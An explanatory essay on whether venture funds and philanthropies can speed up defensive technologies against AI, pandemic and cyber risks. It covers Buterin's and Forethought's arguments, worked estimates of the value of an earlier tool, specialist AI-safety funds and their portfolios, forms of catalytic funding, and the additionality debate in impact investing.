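His example is a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. Pocket air testers detect the virus, filters clean indoor air, and any modern hospital can make the vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends within two months, although only 60 percent of people follow the basic precautions.

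The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that this approach would take too long. If superintelligent AI is about six years away, people also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin suggests two ways to do that, neither of which an early-stage fund can carry out. The first is to make people legally liable for harm their AI does. If that is not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

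### Forethought's argument

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research non-profit Forethought, applies the same idea to particular uses of AI. Forethought wants funders to speed up tools that help people foresee problems, such as AI forecasters, and tools that help them cooperate. For example, if two governments want a treaty but don't trust each other to keep it, an AI inspector that could check compliance without leaking secrets might make the treaty possible. Forethought also wants tools aimed at specific dangers, such as screening systems that stop people from ordering the DNA of a deadly virus.

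Forethought accepts that markets will build most valuable tools soon after they become feasible, and finds it hard to imagine bringing an important one forward by decades. Funding may speed up fashionable products by only a few weeks or months, though it could speed up less profitable or less obvious ones by years. But when AI is improving quickly, even a few months could determine whether a defence is ready before the danger arrives.

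A funder can speed up a tool without building it. Forethought suggests paying for training data, tests of how well a model does the task, or work to prepare institutions to use the tool. Offering a prize for a better test might do more than collecting data directly. For the nurses' diagnostic tool, a funder could pay for carefully checked patient records that developers could use to train every later model.

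Data may also outlast other investments. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) warns that software written to improve one model can become useless when the next model appears, as older translation programs did after deep learning. The paper also points out that a funder can speed something up alone, but slowing it down usually requires agreement, because other developers will otherwise do the work.

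Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) later made the bolder claim that funders might influence which large change comes first. If AI begins rapidly improving itself before it has changed much else, people will face superintelligence with today's institutions, but they will be better prepared if AI first makes them better at forecasting and cooperating. This is plausible, but changing the order of whole transformations would be much harder for a fund than speeding up one forecasting tool.

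### What is an extra year worth?

Suppose an early-warning system for engineered viruses needs $100 million of work and receives $20 million a year, so it will be ready in five years. If a fund adds $20 million at the start, it will be ready in four.

The extra year matters only if somebody releases the virus during the fifth year. Before then, the system wouldn't be ready even with the fund's money, and afterwards it would be ready without it. If there is a 10 percent chance of a release that year, and the system would prevent $1 billion of harm, the expected benefit is $100 million.

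The gain is often less than a year. The team may struggle to hire enough virologists, so each extra dollar achieves less. Other funders may see the new money and spend theirs elsewhere. Progress in AI may also make the remaining work cheaper for everyone.

| What happens | Ready without the extra $20 million | Ready with it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra money does as much work as the rest | 5 years | 4 years | 12 months |
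| Each extra dollar does half as much work | 5 years | 4.5 years | 6 months |
| Other funders withdraw $10 million | 5 years | 4.5 years | 6 months |
| Other funders withdraw $10 million, and each extra dollar does half as much work | 5 years | 4.75 years | 3 months |
| AI halves the cost of the remaining work after three years | 4 years | 3.5 years | 6 months |

If the gain is only three months, the virus has about a 2.5 percent chance of arriving in that time, and the expected benefit falls to $25 million. That is barely more than the fund spent, though the $10 million that others withdrew may do some good elsewhere.

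A fund that backs a defence against a continuing harm does not have to guess when the danger will arrive. If criminals are already using AI to attack hospitals' computers, a defence that arrives a year sooner prevents a year of attacks, however long ago the criminals started.

A safety tool can also make the danger arrive sooner. If work on the early-warning system sped up the virus by three months, the 12-month gain would shrink to nine months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this effect is very small for tools such as automated negotiators, which contribute little to general AI progress. It could be large for tools that automate research, since methods that work in one field may work in another. Training from human feedback, which researchers worried about safety helped develop, made models better at following instructions, but it also helped make ChatGPT good enough to start a rush of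 investment in AI.

AI companies could also relax their own safeguards if defences improve. That would probably be a minor problem for a system that only detects outbreaks, because an attack would still do terrible damage.

### What the specialist funds have backed

Several small investors now specialise in AI safety or defence. Fifth Era's *Meet Our AI Partners* lists some companies backed by Halcyon and Lionheart Ventures, though Fifth Era has invested in both funds and is looking for more investors. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, has named the first investments of Juniper Ventures' second fund.

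| Fund | Focus | Some of its holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF) | AI safety and security | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Chimera Cybersecurity, Lucid Computing |
| Halcyon | AI safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Goodfire, Gray Swan, Lucid Computing |
| Juniper Ventures | Checking that AI systems are safe and reliable | Apollo Research, Alien Labs, Workshop Labs |
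| Lionheart Ventures | AI and mental health | Anthropic, Calm, Lucid Computing |

These funds are very small by the standards of AI. Superscout's directory entry *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)* reports more than 25 companies in the fund's portfolio. At the fund's standard $100,000 each, 25 first investments would cost $2.5 million, the same amount DNV put into Juniper's second fund.

SAIF is the fund most closely connected to Forethought, which says on its *Donate* page that its research led to SAIF's creation. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston asked for start-ups building superhuman forecasting tools and better negotiation tools for trade and treaties. When he later described what SAIF had funded, he listed insurance, cyber defence, protection against biothreats, identity checks, fact verification and data-centre security, but not forecasting or negotiation. Businesses already buy insurance and cyber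 defence, but it is less clear who would buy tools for negotiating treaties.

Some companies also appear in several portfolios, so the funds cannot each take full credit for them. Lucid Computing, whose technology proves where in the world an AI model is running, has money from SAIF, Halcyon and Lionheart. If one of the three had declined, the others might have put in more. Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures* lists Halcyon, Ralston and Matt Clifford of Entrepreneur First in a single $4.2 million round for Asymmetric.

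Entrepreneur First, a London investor, tries to create new companies. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a programme for founders who want to build defences against pandemics, cybercrime and other threats. The programme pays their living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for a co-founder and an idea. Entrepreneur First can then invest $125,000 for 8 percent of the company, valuing it at about $1.6 million, and another $125,000 that converts into shares later. Microsoft offered companies in the programme up to $350,000 in cloud credits, more than Entrepreneur First's own investment.

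Like the funds that develop ideas in their own laboratories, Entrepreneur First usually gets involved before anyone has settled on a product, so it might lead a talented engineer to start a company that detects pandemics instead of one that automates refunds. But some founders who apply will already have wanted to work on defence.

Halcyon makes grants as well as investments, and also helps to start organisations. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in a profile on FounderLodge that in two years Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organisations and companies, which went on to raise over $300 million. That is impressive for a new fund, but it shows that other investors wanted these companies, so some might have raised money without Halcyon.

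### Would ordinary investors have paid anyway?

Companies that sell AI safety products raised about $626 million in 2025, up from $369 million in 2024, according to New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*. That was only about a quarter of 1 percent of the venture money invested in AI in 2025, but far more than the specialist funds seem able to provide, so ordinary investors must have supplied much of it. Chris_Leong's *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship* notes that Menlo Ventures, a large general venture firm, led a funding round for Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally.

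Ordinary investors say they want more of these companies. Project Liberty's *Pioneering VC Survey* found that over 90 percent of 56 venture investors saw major opportunities in tools for responsible AI. Investors who answer a survey on this subject are probably more interested than most, and saying that an opportunity exists doesn't commit them to investing. Still, if nine out of ten other investors like the same products, a specialist fund should worry about competition.

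A specialist fund could still matter by investing before anyone else will. Goodfire might never have reached Menlo without earlier backers.

The search for profit can also lead a fund away from its purpose. Lionheart says it backs "the wise development of transformative technologies", but its holdings include the meditation app Calm. It also owns part of Anthropic, as does AIX Ventures, a fund without Lionheart's stated ethical mission. Lionheart may have chosen both investments for good reasons, but they do not show on their own that it invests differently from other funds. Chris_Leong warns that Entrepreneur First's programme may produce autonomous weapons or medical diagnostic software, which may do little to reduce the risk of human extinction. The medical software would suit an investor who wants to help rural nurses, so no one can tell whether a fund has drifted from its goal until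 it says what that goal is.

Investing for social benefit is a cautionary example for funds set up to steer AI. *Making Impact Investing More Than Just Well-Meaning Capital* (Casalini and Vecchi, 2022) argues that as money and new financial firms poured into the field, investors stopped paying much attention to whether their money made a difference.

### The large philanthropies

Grant-makers have far more to spend than the specialist venture funds. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026.

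The OpenAI Foundation is growing faster still. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor said the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, as part of a plan that includes $25 billion for curing diseases and preparing society for AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this preparation, which covers biological threats, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

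Zaremba's plan for cyber defence shows how a funder can look for work that would not happen without its money. Large companies can pay to protect themselves, so the foundation expects to concentrate on organisations that cannot. But its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, so the more OpenAI succeeds in building powerful AI, the more the foundation can spend on protecting people from it. A fair account of the foundation's effect would include this dependence on OpenAI's success as well as the protection it funds.

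OpenAI itself also announced $1 billion in September 2026 for subsidised cyber-defence products, training and support for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Some of this is discounted access to OpenAI's own models, so it may cost the company much less than $1 billion. Even so, if a small fund backs a cyber-defence start-up, an AI company could offer the start-up's customers something similar at a discount.

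Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, plans to spend $500 million over five years. It has so far funded few people who design AI, although Michele Jawando, president of one of the foundations, says in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* that "AI is not destiny, it is design". Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes $500,000 grants to policy institutes, a journalism centre and campaign groups, and $3 million for public discussions about AI, partly in libraries.

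These grants could lead to laws or public pressure that change what companies build. If they do, they might matter more than an investment in any one product, because a law applies to every company. But it would be very hard to trace a law back to a grant.

Small grants may still matter even with so much money coming. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* points out that large grants go to established organisations, which somebody had to fund when they were new. This argument is weaker if a large foundation would have funded the new organisation six months later.

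### Paying for products with few customers

Buying shares is a poor way to fund a product that will never earn back its cost. Suppose a tool for nurses costs $10 million to develop and would earn $6 million. Investors who want a profit will refuse to fund it alone. But if a foundation gives $5 million, investors can put in the other $5 million and get back $6 million. The foundation gets the tool for half its cost, though it has given more than necessary if the investors would have put in more.

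Tideline's *Catalytic Capital* describes a middle course, in which an investor accepts more risk or a lower return than usual so that others will join. The foundation in the example could buy shares for $5 million and agree to be paid after the other investors. It would then recover up to $1 million if the tool sold as expected.

| Form of funding | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
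| Shares | Customers will pay enough to make a profit | The investor may push the company towards richer customers |
| Grant | The work benefits many people but has few buyers | The funder pays even if the work fails |
| Prize | The goal is easy to measure but nobody knows how to reach it | Teams have to pay their own costs first |
| Promise to buy | A product is nearly ready but its users are poor | Companies must trust the buyer to pay years later |

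Public data is a good candidate for grants. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million from the OpenAI Foundation for scientific datasets. They argue that some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. One grant supports open data and blind competitions to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug. A company that owned the data might earn more by keeping it secret, which would remove most of the public benefit.

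The largest test of a promise to buy involved vaccines for pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death in young children. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pay for these vaccines in poor countries. Pfizer and GSK already had suitable vaccines close to approval, so the promise mainly gave them a reason to produce more. A similar promise could increase production of a diagnostic tool that has passed its trials but that no health ministry can afford. There is evidence that vaccine makers spend only a few cents on research for each extra dollar of sales, which suggests that a promise to buy would do less for a tool that nobody has started to develop.

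A buyer offering a prize or contract must also be able to specify what it wants, such as "a tool that correctly identifies 95 percent of malaria cases." "An AI that helps countries cooperate" is too vague, so grants are probably better for most of Forethought's coordination tools.

### When have impact investors made a difference?

Impact investors, who want social benefits as well as financial returns, have argued for years about additionality, which means achieving something that would not have happened without the investment. *When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?* (Brest and Born, 2013, Stanford Social Innovation Review) says that an investment has no impact without it. Investors who accept a lower return can meet this test fairly easily by paying for something that others will not. Brest and Born thought investors could also meet it while earning a normal return, but that this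 "doesn't happen nearly as often as many boosters would have you believe" (quoted in illuminem).

A fund's effect depends heavily on the type of investment it makes. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The G8 Task Force Report* gives the example of buying shares in the telephone company AT&T, which doesn't get anyone a phone because the money goes to the shares' previous owner. Venture capital is a middle case. A specialist investor may understand a company that ordinary investors have overlooked, but adds little if ordinary investors are already giving the company enough money.

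Choi defends investments that earn normal returns, even when the other investors care only about profit. Pension funds and endowments have far more money than charities, and that money can help a useful company grow faster. This is a reason to attract more money to AI safety, but not a reason to credit a particular fund with the company's growth.

*Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?*, a 2020 review by Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, found fairly good evidence that shareholders can improve companies by pressing managers for specific changes, and weaker evidence that moving money between companies has an effect. Shareholders succeed more often when the change is cheap and they have more influence. Moving money works best when a company's growth depends on outside finance that is hard to get. Most of this research concerns large listed companies, so it is only a rough guide to start-ups.

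For AI, this suggests that an investor could persuade a start-up to publish its safety tests more easily than to abandon its best customers.

### What would a fund have to publish?

Brown (2025) asks whether an ordinary investor would have funded a deal on identical terms. A fund can answer this more honestly before it invests than after the company succeeds. To show that it had steered anything, a fund would need to publish:

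- its estimate, written before each investment, of the chance that the company would raise the money anyway, and any rival offers it knew of;
- any terms it accepted that an ordinary investor would have refused;
- what happened to every company it funded, including the failures, and to those it narrowly rejected;
- when each tool reached users, who those users were, and when a rival offered something similar.

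Few investors have tried to assess whether their investments achieved anything that would not have happened anyway. According to illuminem, Brest wrote in 2013 that he knew of no attempt to assess this "additionality" for a particular investment.

A single small fund would have trouble proving its effect even if it published everything. Suppose 60 percent of the 25 companies it funded are still operating after three years, compared with 40 percent of 25 similar companies that it narrowly rejected. Chance could explain this 20-point difference, because with so few companies the margin of error is about 27 points either way. If five funds of this size pooled their records and found the same difference, the margin would fall to about 12 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain it. The funds would have to count each company only once, even if several of them had backed it.

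Funds could make a fairer comparison between the companies they back and those they reject by drawing lots among applicants they are unsure about. The money would still go to promising companies, and only luck would determine which of these applicants received it.

Even a clear result would show only that the money helped the companies survive. E.T. Jackson's *Module 10* describes how the fund manager Bridges Ventures distinguishes an investor's contribution to a company from the company's contribution to society. A fund could save a forecasting start-up and still have almost no effect on AI if a rival would have sold the same tool a month later.
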